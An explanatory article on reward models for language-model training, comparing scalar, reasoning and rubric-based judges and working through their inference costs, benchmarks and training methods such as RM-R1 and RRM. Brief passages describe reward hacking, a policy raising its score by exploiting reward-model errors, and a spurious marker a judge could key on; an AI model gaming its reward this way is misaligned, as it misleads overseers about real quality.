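# Inference cost of reasoning-based and rubric-based reward models

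## Reward models, written judgments and rubrics

A reward model scores or compares a language model's responses to provide the signal the language model learns from. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT and similar chat systems. The simplest reward models output only a number. Others write text before giving a verdict. Some of these reason at length about the responses, while others first write a short list of criteria and then judge the responses against it. Writing often makes the verdict more accurate, but each token takes time to generate and a training run needs a very large number of verdicts. Anyone who trains a language model this way therefore has to decide how much the reward model should write for each verdict.

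### What a reward model is for

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt and receives a reward for it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, and each response it produces during training is a *rollout*. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by running the policy's code against unit tests or comparing its final answer with the known one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers need problems with an accessible correct answer. Letters of condolence, summaries and general advice have no such answer.

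RLHF uses people's preferences to train a language model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) describes the usual steps. Labellers see a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. A copy of the language model is trained on these marks to predict which of two texts people would prefer. Its output then replaces the labellers' judgments, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to update the policy.

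A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the standard it is meant to measure. Labellers disagree, which caps a reward model's accuracy at 60 to 70% on some older test sets. Training can also exploit the reward model's errors, raising a policy's score without making the policy better by that standard. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### One comparison judged three ways

An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the kinds of output. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct response is one sentence that names quantum superposition as the idea behind the thought experiment. One wrong response is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Another repeats the error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature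 of quantum mechanics.

A *scalar reward model* outputs one number per response and writes no text. Engineers usually build one by replacing a language model's last layer, which would choose the next token, with a layer that returns a single value. One such model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave the correct response 4.48, the variant with a one-word error 4.47, and the longer wrong response 4.66. The error barely lowered the score and the extra length raised it, but the model's output doesn't show why.

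Scalar models usually learn their scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises this probability for the responses that labellers chose. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten to all of them would change nothing. Put into the formula, the cat scores give the longer wrong response a 54% chance of beating the correct one, and make the other comparison a coin toss.

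A *generative reward model*, or *judge*, keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its judgment as text. The text it writes between reading the responses and deciding is the *evaluation trace*. The *verdict* is the final label or score, often a single token such as A or B. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, express the probability of a trace $J$, made of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$, followed by a verdict $v$, as

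$$P(J, v \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, y_1, y_2, w_{<t})\right] P(v \mid x, y_1, y_2, J).$$

The product is over the tokens of the trace, each of which depends on all the tokens before it. The last factor is the probability of the verdict given everything the judge has written. Inference time grows with $T$, the number of tokens in the trace, because the judge generates them one after another. When $T$ is zero, the judge gives its verdict immediately after reading the two responses, so a generative model can also be fast.

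A *reasoning reward model* is a judge trained to write a long trace. The term comes from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the cat example, such a judge might first set out what the thought experiment is about and identify a cat both alive and dead as a case of superposition. It might then add that entanglement concerns linked particles, find the error in the longer response, consider whether the extra clause makes up for it, and end with a verdict for the correct response. Zhu and colleagues report that traces from one RM-R1 model with 32 billion parameters average about 1,100 tokens on RM-Bench. Traces also vary because the judge samples its tokens, and a second run on the same case can end in the opposite verdict. A common remedy is *vote@n*, which takes the majority verdict of n independent runs and so requires n traces instead of one.

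A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging responses to one particular prompt. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric reward models, traces the idea to attempts in education to counter the halo effect, in which an examiner's overall impression influences the whole mark. A *rubric-based reward model* writes or retrieves a rubric and then judges responses against it. In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a generator reads only the prompt and produces criteria $R(x) = \{c_1, \ldots, c_k\}$. A judge then reads the prompt, both responses and the criteria, and picks the verdict $v$ with the higher probability $P(v \mid x, y_1, y_2, R(x))$.

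In the Schrödinger's cat example, a rubric might require a response to name superposition, describe the cat as both alive and dead until observed, and stay within two sentences. The correct response meets all three criteria, while the longer, wrong response fails the first.

These checks can be turned into a reward in two ways. A judge can score each criterion separately, and a program can take the weighted average, $\sum_i w_i s_i / \sum_i w_i$. With a weight of 2 on the first criterion and 1 on each of the others, the correct response gets 1 and the wrong one gets 0.5. Scoring each criterion separately takes more work as the number of criteria grows. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list and give one overall verdict. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* cites an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues in which the overall verdict did better.

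The cat rubric works because its writer already had the answer. A generator weaker at physics would have written a criterion requiring an accurate explanation of the concept without naming it, and the judge would still have had to identify the concept.

### Pairs, single scores and two training methods

*Pairwise* judging compares two responses, and *pointwise* judging scores one response alone. Scalar models learn from pairs but score pointwise. Pairwise judges are known to have positional bias, meaning that the order of the two responses can change the verdict. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs each judge twice per pair with the order swapped, which doubles the compute.

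Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) amounts to replacing the score $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a constant. If a reward model is used, it only labels the pairs, which can be done before training starts.

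*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group. In *AgentMath*'s (2025) version, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely.

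If all four responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO also needs one number for every rollout, so a pairwise judge requires a rule for turning wins into scores. Because the rollouts are new at each step, the judge has to score them during training, where a slow judge can delay the whole run.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly compare reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of cases with a known better response. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ranks that response first. Four benchmarks are most relevant here.

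- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, tests chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning in maths and code. Each case is a pair, so random guessing scores 50%.
- Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ask mostly for the one good response among four, which puts random guessing at 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally right.
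- RM-Bench tests whether a model can spot a subtle error when length and formatting point the other way. Random guessing scores 50%, and the model with the best average in the original results got only 46.6% on the hard cases, where the wrong response has the more attractive style.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one objectively correct response. A pairwise judge that contradicts itself when the order changes counts as wrong.

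Under the JudgeBench rule, a pairwise judge that guessed at random on each reading would be right both times in a quarter of cases. A scalar model, whose scores do not depend on order, would be right in half of cases by chance. A score of 41% may therefore be better than chance for a pairwise judge, but it is worse than chance for a scalar model.

Scores from different papers also may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the ties from RewardBench 2, sets aside another 500 cases for developing its method, and tests on the remaining 1,263. Liu and colleagues report only the instruction-following and staying-on-topic parts for Rubric-RM, the reward model they built on OpenRubrics. Scores for the same model can also differ. Chen and colleagues report 79.1% on RM-Bench for their 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model built on Qwen, while Zhu and colleagues list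 it at 73.1%. A lead of two or three points across papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

High accuracy does not guarantee a good training signal either. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. They then trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some high scorers did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

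### Where the two families overlap

Reasoning judges and rubric judges overlap. For chat prompts, RM-R1 writes a rubric inside its chain of reasoning. In an example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, then assessed the two responses against those criteria. Most rubric judges also write some reasoning. Rubric-RM's judge, for example, briefly explains which criteria each response meets before it chooses. A judge can also use criteria without having to write them. The CAMEL judge's instructions include the same fixed list, from safety to helpfulness, for every case.

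To compare inference costs, it helps to ask what a system writes, how long the text is, and whether it can be reused. RM-R1 writes its rubric after reading both responses, as part of one long trace, and writes a new one for each pair. A rubric that depends only on the prompt can be used for every response to that prompt, so a training run can generate it once and store it.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes methods that derive criteria from quality differences between the candidate responses. Criteria written this way at judging time may not suit the next set of rollouts. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, a fixed rubric can also miss new kinds of failure as the policy changes, and the policy can learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially. Rewriting the rubric during training helps, but doing so uses some of the compute that storing the rubric had saved.

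## What a judgment costs

A judge first reads the prompt, the responses and any rubric (*prefill*), then writes its trace and verdict (*decoding*). Writing a token takes far longer than reading one, so the length of the trace usually determines how long a judgment takes. In published comparisons, generative reward models use from about 5 to about 1,100 times the resources of scalar ones, depending heavily on the unit of measurement.

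### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

The judge model has its whole input before it starts, so it can process all the input tokens together in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. It needs a separate forward pass for each token it writes. A *key-value cache* stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to process them again, but the model still can't write token 301 until it has written token 300.

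*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes such differences with two quantities. *Work* is the total number of operations, and *depth* is the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. A scalar reward model has a depth of one forward pass, and a judge adds another pass for every token it writes. Extra hardware can share out the work of many judgments, but a judge still has to generate the tokens of each judgment in order.

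Decoding is slow mainly because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory at every step, and if it is serving a single request, it uses them for only one token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a common data-centre GPU. The weights take up 14 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic alone would take about 0.05 milliseconds. A 1,000-token trace therefore needs at least 7 seconds, during which the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle.

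*Inference Arithmetic*, an online guide, estimates latency for a 69-billion-parameter model on faster hardware. Reading 1,024 tokens takes 36.6 milliseconds and writing one token takes 12.75, so the judge could read the whole input in the time it needs to write three tokens. A request that reads 1,024 tokens and writes 1,024 takes 13.1 seconds, nearly all of it for writing. These figures assume the hardware runs at its peak speed.

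*Batching* puts the idle arithmetic units to use. Once the chip has fetched the weights, it can apply them to many requests in the same step. The 12.75-millisecond step in *Inference Arithmetic* covers 64 requests, and the guide's formula gives 15.4 seconds for all 64 to finish, or 0.24 seconds of machine time each. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) puts both phases into a formula for the time a request takes:

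$$L = \underbrace{ax^2 + bx + c}_{\text{prefill}} + \underbrace{y\,(d + eB + fBx)}_{\text{decoding}},$$

where $x$ is the number of input tokens, $y$ the number of output tokens and $B$ the number of requests in the batch. The other letters are constants for a given model and machine. The constant $d$ is the time to load the weights, which all the requests share. The terms with $B$ make each step slower as the batch grows. One reason, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is that every request has its own key-value cache for the chip to fetch, so batching doesn't help with that part.

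In this formula, decoding time is proportional to $y$, whatever the tokens contain. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) supports this with an experiment comparing a judge that writes ordinary text with one that passes numerical vectors from step to step instead of words. With both held to exactly 50 output steps per case, they took 46.5 and 45.7 seconds, respectively, on the same benchmark cases. The vector-based judge can save time only by taking fewer steps.

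### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers report the inference cost of judging in four main ways. *Generated tokens* are the tokens a judge writes. *Wall-clock time* is how long the result takes to arrive. *Throughput* is the number of tokens or judgments a machine completes per second. *GPU-hours* are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run.

Counts of generated tokens are easy to compare because they don't depend on hardware, but they don't account for the input the model reads or for the model's size. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. By that rule, generating 300 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter judge takes more arithmetic than generating 1,000 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

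A larger batch completes more judgments per second but makes each one slower. Chat services have to limit batch size because a person is waiting for the answer. No one is waiting for an individual verdict in a training run, so the batches can be larger, although in a simple setup the policy's next update still has to wait for the last verdict.

Wall-clock time can also understate computation. *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses five 8-billion-parameter models to write notes on aspects of each response, such as its facts and style, and then gives the notes to a scalar reward model. With the five running in parallel, 1,000 samples took 22.8 seconds, against 18.7 for a scalar model without notes. That is only 22% more time, but GPU-hours would also count the work of the five extra models.

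The same caution applies to a common remedy for slow judges. Chen and colleagues suggest letting the policy generate its next batch of rollouts while the judge scores the current one. The time per step then falls from the sum of the two stages to the longer of the two, which saves at most half. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that separating reward computation from the training loop shortened training by up to 30%. *Think Twice* (2025) argues that this kind of setup keeps a reasoning judge from delaying training. I think that's true only if the judge scores rollouts as fast as the policy produces them. The judge also still uses as many GPU-hours, and the policy generates each batch before it has learned from the previous one.

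How much GPU time judging takes relative to generation also depends on the size of the policy model. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), ordinary reward models that wrote no text used 33.5% as much GPU time as a 7-billion-parameter policy needed to generate the responses, and 9.1% as much as a 70-billion-parameter policy needed.

*Prefix caching* reduces the compute needed to process input without changing the token count. If several calls begin with the same text, the server can process that text once and reuse the results. With vote@n, the calls share their entire input. When a judge compares many rollouts with one reference response, the reference should be counted as shared text only if it comes before the rollout, because the shared text ends where the rollout begins.

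### One training prompt, worked through

In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues write the cost of rewards in a reinforcement learning run as

$$C_{\text{reward}} \approx I \cdot Q \cdot K \cdot C_{\text{score}},$$

where $I$ is the number of training iterations, $Q$ the number of prompts in each, $K$ the number of rollouts per prompt and $C_{\text{score}}$ the cost of scoring one rollout. The first three numbers multiply any waste in the fourth.

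Suppose a pairwise judge compares each rollout with a fixed reference response twice, once in each order, because positional bias can be large. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter judge called RewardAnything on JudgeBench. It was right in 77.1% of cases when the better response came first, in 65.1% when it came second, and in 62.6% both times.

Each prompt then needs $2K$ calls. If a generator writes a rubric of $R$ tokens once, and the judge writes a trace of $J$ tokens in every call, the total number of written tokens is

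$$R + 2KJ.$$

With $K = 8$ rollouts, a rubric of $R = 200$ tokens and traces of $J = 300$ tokens, a judge that reuses one rubric across all $2K = 16$ calls writes $R + 2KJ$, or 5,000 tokens. If it writes a new rubric in every call, the total is $2K(R+J)$, or 8,000. A reasoning judge that writes a 1,000-token chain in each call and no separate rubric needs 16,000.

The table also gives the longest chain and the machine time. The longest chain is the number of tokens that must be generated one after another if all 16 calls run in parallel. The machine time is based on the figures from *Inference Arithmetic*, assuming batches of 64 requests, 1,024 input tokens per call and no prefix caching.

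| Method | Tokens written | Longest chain | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric written once, 300-token traces | 5,000 | 500 | 1.6 s |
| Rubric rewritten in every call, 300-token traces | 8,000 | 500 | 2.2 s |
| 1,000-token reasoning chains | 16,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 s |

The reasoning judge writes 3.2 times as many tokens as the first system, and its longest chain is twice as long. It uses only about 2.4 times as much machine time, because both systems read the same amount of input. In a full batch, reading 1,024 tokens takes as much machine time as writing about 180, which is too much to ignore when a trace is only 300 tokens long. A short run of 100 iterations with 128 prompts each would take about 6 hours on this one machine with the first system and about 13 with the reasoning judge.

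Reusing the rubric saves 3,000 tokens here by removing 15 of its 16 copies. It can't save much more, because the remaining copy is only 4% of the new total and the traces are the other 96%. Cutting the traces from 300 tokens to 100 would bring the total down to 1,800. With 100-token traces, even a system that rewrote its rubric in every call would need only 4,800 tokens, slightly fewer than a system with a reused rubric and 300-token traces. Trace length therefore matters more than reuse, at least with numbers like these.

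Reusing the rubric saves a larger share of tokens when traces are very short. If the judge reads the rubric and writes only a one-token verdict, reuse cuts the total from 3,216 tokens to 216. Reuse can also shorten the wait. If the generator writes the rubric before training starts, or while the policy is producing its rollouts, the longest chain in the table's first row falls from 500 tokens to 300.

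### Other ways to organise the judging

Comparing rollouts with a reference takes little compute, but the scores are coarse. If the reward counts only wins, a rollout can win twice, once or not at all, so only three scores are possible. As the policy improves, all eight rollouts may beat the reference both times, and that prompt then provides no training signal for GRPO. This is one reason to use a method that takes more compute.

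The alternatives below use the same numbers as before. $J$ is the number of tokens written about one response, pair or criterion, depending on the method. There are $m = 5$ criteria and $n = 5$ votes.

| Method | Tokens written | Total | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rollout against a reference, both orders | $R + 2KJ$ | 5,000 | 500 |
| All pairs of rollouts, both orders | $R + K(K-1)J$ | 17,000 | 500 |
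| Each rollout alone, one call | $R + KJ$ | 2,600 | 500 |
| Each rollout alone, one call per criterion | $R + mKJ$ | 12,200 | 500 |
| Reference comparison with vote@5 | $R + 2nKJ$ | 24,200 | 500 |
| All rollouts in one listwise trace | $R + KJ$ | 2,600 | 2,600 |

Comparing all pairs gives a finer ranking, but the number of calls grows with the square of the number of rollouts. Going from 8 rollouts to 16 raises the total from 17,000 tokens to 72,200 when comparing all pairs, and from 5,000 to 9,800 when comparing with a reference.

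With one call per criterion, the token total depends largely on whether the traces get shorter. The total is 12,200 if the judge writes 300 tokens about each criterion, but 2,600 if it writes 60, the same as for one call covering all five. The judge still has to read each response five times, unless the prompt template puts the criterion after the response so that prefix caching can reduce the repeated processing.

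Voting multiplies the number of reasoning traces but adds little latency if there is enough hardware to run the votes in parallel. The votes can share one rubric, but writing a new one for each of the five votes would add only 800 tokens to the 24,200, so there is little reason to avoid it here if varied rubrics make the votes more independent.

*Listwise* scoring uses one trace to score all the rollouts. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, LatentRM, which prompts a model to write rubrics, evaluate each response against them, and score each one from 0 to 10. A scalar reward model then reads the whole trace and produces the final scores in one further pass. The method suits GRPO, and Lee and colleagues used it to train a policy with four rollouts per prompt.

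A listwise judge discusses each response once, while comparing each response with a reference in both orders means discussing it twice, so the listwise judge writes roughly half as many tokens. But it writes them all in a single sequence. At 12.75 milliseconds per token, 2,600 tokens take 33 seconds, while the 500-token chain takes about 6 seconds. A listwise trace also grows with every extra rollout. The responses still appear in some order, so a careful user might want to repeat the judgment with the order shuffled, which would cancel the saving in tokens.

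The longer trace improved accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests. LatentRM got 82.8% on RM-Bench, against 75.7% for a scalar reward model with the same 4-billion-parameter base and training data. Lee and colleagues didn't compare LatentRM with a pairwise version of itself, so we can't tell from these results whether judging everything together lowers accuracy.

### Why published ratios run from 5 to 1,100

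The survey by Liu and colleagues collects direct comparisons from three papers. The last column here adds what each ratio measures.

| Source | Cheaper model | Generative model | Ratio | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Structural Reward Model*, public data | 18.7 s | 92.5 s | 4.95 | time per 1,000 samples |
| *Structural Reward Model*, industrial data | 21.3 s | 106.1 s | 4.98 | time per 1,000 samples |
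| Wang and colleagues | under 0.1 s | over 10 s | over 100 | time per task |
| Zhu and colleagues, RewardBench | 1 token | about 900 tokens | about 900 | tokens written |
| Zhu and colleagues, RM-Bench | 1 token | about 1,100 tokens | about 1,100 | tokens written |

The survey attributes the larger gaps to more complex reasoning, for which judges write hundreds or thousands of tokens. That must be part of the explanation, but changing the unit of measurement could account for most of the spread even with the same judge. As a scalar reward model, the 69-billion-parameter model in *Inference Arithmetic* would read 1,024 tokens and finish in 36.6 milliseconds. As a judge, it would read the same input and write another 1,024 tokens. The judge writes about 1,000 times as many tokens, if the scalar score counts as one token. It takes about 360 times as long to answer a single request, but uses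 only 6.6 times as much machine time in a batch of 64.

The ratios near 5 seem to come from batched measurements. The generative model in *Structural Reward Model* took 0.09 seconds per sample. In that time, a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 could write only about 13 tokens if it handled one request at a time. The paper doesn't give the trace length, hardware or batch size for these timings, so they are hard to apply to another system.

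Wang and colleagues' figures look more like the latency of a single request. Their ratio comes from two rough bounds, under 0.1 seconds and over 10 seconds. Model size doesn't explain it, because the scalar models they timed are larger (70 billion parameters) than the generative ones (8 to 49 billion).

Zhu and colleagues count only output tokens. The model that generates fewer tokens in their comparison is a 14-billion-parameter version of the CAMEL judge that stops after a one-token verdict, not a scalar reward model. The ratio of 900 excludes the computation this model needs to read both responses. It also doesn't account for the size of the RM-R1 model, which has 32 billion parameters and so needs more than twice as much arithmetic per token.

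For a training run, the batched ratio is probably the most relevant of the three, since a run can keep its batches full. A factor of about 5 is much easier to accept than a factor of 1,000, but the extra compute still has to improve the judgments. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same kind of data, with each judging one response against one stated principle. The generative model scored higher on RM-Bench (86.2% against 83.6%) and JudgeBench (81.4% against 76.3%), even though its base model was less than half the size. It scored lower (83.8% against 91.6%) on PrincipleBench, their own set of 487 cases about qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition. They suspect that judges built on reasoning models give too much weight to correctness when the question is about something else.

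## RM-R1, RRM and DeepSeek-GRM: judging by long reasoning

A scalar reward model makes one pass through its layers for each response, however hard the response is to judge. A judge that writes out its reasoning can take more steps on harder cases. For example, it can solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the response's, and, if they differ, search for the step where the two solutions diverge. Chen and colleagues, who built RM-R1, expect reasoning judges to become more important for this reason.

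Results on RM-Bench show how much long reasoning can help. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar reward model, scored 91.8% on the easy cases, where the correct response also has the more attractive style. The best RM-R1 model, with less than half as many parameters, scored 89.5%. On the hard cases, where style favours the wrong response, the scalar model fell to 44.8% and RM-R1 only to 76.7%. But the scalar model led on RewardBench, by 95.1% to 90.9%, so the advantage of long reasoning doesn't hold on every benchmark.

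A judge can also gain from sampling several traces and combining them, whereas a scalar model returns the same number on every run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to benefit from this sampling in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*.

### How RM-R1 learns to judge

Chen and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of general chat models, in sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The first training stage is *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate text from a stronger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 pairs of responses and wrote out its reasoning. About a quarter of these reasoning traces were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 used the failed trace and the correct verdict to write a new trace that reached that verdict. The Qwen models then learned to predict all the traces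 token by token.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, on about 64,000 pairs. The judge now takes the role of the policy. It writes seven judgments of each pair, and each judgment $j$ with verdict $\hat{l}$ earns

$$R(j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \hat{l} \text{ matches the label,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A penalty keeps the judge from drifting too far from the distilled model. The reward doesn't depend on length, so a correct verdict after 3,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 300. The only limit on length is a cap of 8,192 tokens. In the 14-billion-parameter model, traces first got shorter during this stage and then grew again. When Chen and colleagues skipped distillation, traces grew steadily from the start, and the reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

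Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts also limits it to the quality of its labels. In one part of the training data, a marker that opens a chat turn appeared consistently in the rejected responses but not in the chosen ones. A judge could have earned full reward there by looking for the marker. Chen and colleagues removed that part, which made up about 30% of their largest source.

The prompt for the Qwen models defines a format called *Chain-of-Rubrics*. The judge first classifies the user's request as chat or reasoning. For reasoning, which includes maths, code and questions that need specialist knowledge, the judge writes its own solution and checks both responses against it. For chat, which includes safety, it writes a rubric with weights, justifies the weights, and evaluates the responses criterion by criterion. In both cases it supports the evaluation with quotations or summaries of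 the responses.

This format uses many tokens on text that adds no analysis. In the sickle-cell example, about 40% of the words in RM-R1's trace repeat the two responses, which are already in the prompt. The rubric and its justification take up another 30%, and the comparison makes up less than a third. Quoting may still help the judge keep track of the details, but Chen and colleagues didn't test a version without it.

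RM-R1 also includes models built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family that already reasons at length. These models skip distillation and start with reinforcement learning. Their prompt calls for an impartial evaluation and a verdict but doesn't specify how to reason.

### What the reasoning adds

Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which originally scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning with a plain judging prompt raised the score to 89.5%. Asking for a rubric raised it to 90.1%, sorting requests into chat and reasoning raised it to 90.8%, and distillation raised it to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained.

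All of those judges write an evaluation. To see what writing one contributes, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model to output only the verdict. The table includes RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| RM-R1, all data | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
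| Verdict only, 9,000 examples | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distilled traces, 9,000 examples | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

The average gain is 3.8 points on the full data but only half a point on RewardBench, so RewardBench alone would give little reason to generate the reasoning trace.

The comparison also changes the training method along with the trace, since RM-R1 learned by reinforcement learning and the verdict-only model learned by imitation. In the two rows with 9,000 examples, both models learned by imitation, but the distilled model was trained on traces from Claude and o3, which contain much more information than a label. These traces seem to help most on RMB, where distillation on 9,000 examples alone gives 72.0%.

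The models built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen fit this reading. At 32 billion parameters, the version without Claude's and o3's traces scores 69.8% on RMB, 3.2 points less than the version with them, but on the maths part of RM-Bench it scores 91.8% against 80.2%. Learning long reasoning from maths and code helps a model judge maths and code, but good judgment about chat may have to come from another source.

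Chen and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter judge under output limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and tested each version under the limit it had trained with. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose with the limit. The cost probably rises more slowly than the limit, because a higher limit only adds tokens when the judge would otherwise have been cut off. If a typical trace has about 1,000 tokens, few will exceed 4,096 even when the limit is 8,192.

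### RRM: reasoning without a teacher, and tournaments

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge, RRM, that learns without example traces. RRM also starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and trains with GRPO on a reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict. Its prompt has a fixed list of criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness, instead of a rubric for each case. About 180,000 of the roughly 420,000 training pairs come from questions with checkable answers, so a program could pair correct responses with incorrect ones without human labels.

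RRM's developers trained another judge on the same data and base model, but had it answer directly. At 32 billion parameters, RRM scored 91.2% on RewardBench and the direct judge 90.4%. RRM was further ahead on maths and code (98.3% to 90.9%), but behind on the harder chat prompts (81.1% to 85.1%). At 7 billion parameters, RRM was 10.5 points ahead on maths and code and 4.8 points behind on safety.

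This is probably the cleanest test of long reasoning among the three systems, and it suggests that on some kinds of prompt the trace lowers accuracy as well as using more tokens. One possible reason is that RRM keeps reconsidering its judgement. Words such as "wait" and "verify" appear in 63% of its traces, against 53% for the model it started from. Reconsidering can catch an error in a maths problem, but in a chat comparison with no clear answer it can just as easily replace a good first judgement with a worse one.

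One of the two ways RRM can use more compute is to think for longer, up to a limit that the user sets. After the limit, the judge gets 100 tokens to state its verdict, which never took more than that. Raising the limit increased accuracy on RewardBench for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

RRM can also make more comparisons. It takes exactly two responses as input, so ranking a larger group requires a tournament. In a *knockout*, only the winner of each comparison advances, which takes $n-1$ comparisons for $n$ responses. In a *round robin*, every response is compared with every other, which takes $n(n-1)/2$. The Elo system then converts the wins and losses into a score for each response. A knockout identifies only a winner, but GRPO needs a score for every rollout, so the round robin is the natural choice for training.

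To compare them, RRM picked the best of eight solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The second column gives the number of judgments per problem, assuming the round robin compares every pair. The last two rows use eight votes per comparison.

| Method | Judgments | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Knockout, vote@8 | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
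| Round robin, vote@8 | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

A perfect judge would have scored 91.7%. Choosing the most common final answer, which needs no judge, gave 86.8%. With 7 judgments, replacing the 7-billion-parameter judge with the 32-billion one adds 1.8 points and takes between four and five times as much arithmetic per token. Going from 7 judgments to 224 with the larger judge adds half a point and requires 32 times as many traces. A larger judge is therefore a better use of extra compute here than more judgments.

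The knockout can still take longer than a round robin, because its three rounds have to run in sequence, each waiting for the previous round's traces to finish. A round robin can run all 28 comparisons at the same time, so with enough hardware it takes about as long as one trace.

Voting helps more when the judge is weaker. On RewardBench, voting over 16 judgments raised RRM-7B's score from 82.2% to 84.8%, but RRM-32B's only from 91.2% to 91.9%. In both cases, voting takes 16 times as many written tokens as a single judgment.

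### DeepSeek-GRM: many samples of a shorter judgment

DeepSeek-GRM first writes *principles*, which are criteria with weights, then a critique of the responses, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each response. It reads the responses before it writes the principles, so the principles can address differences between those responses. The same model does all of this in one trace. When Liu and colleagues removed the principles, the model's average over four sets of benchmark cases fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

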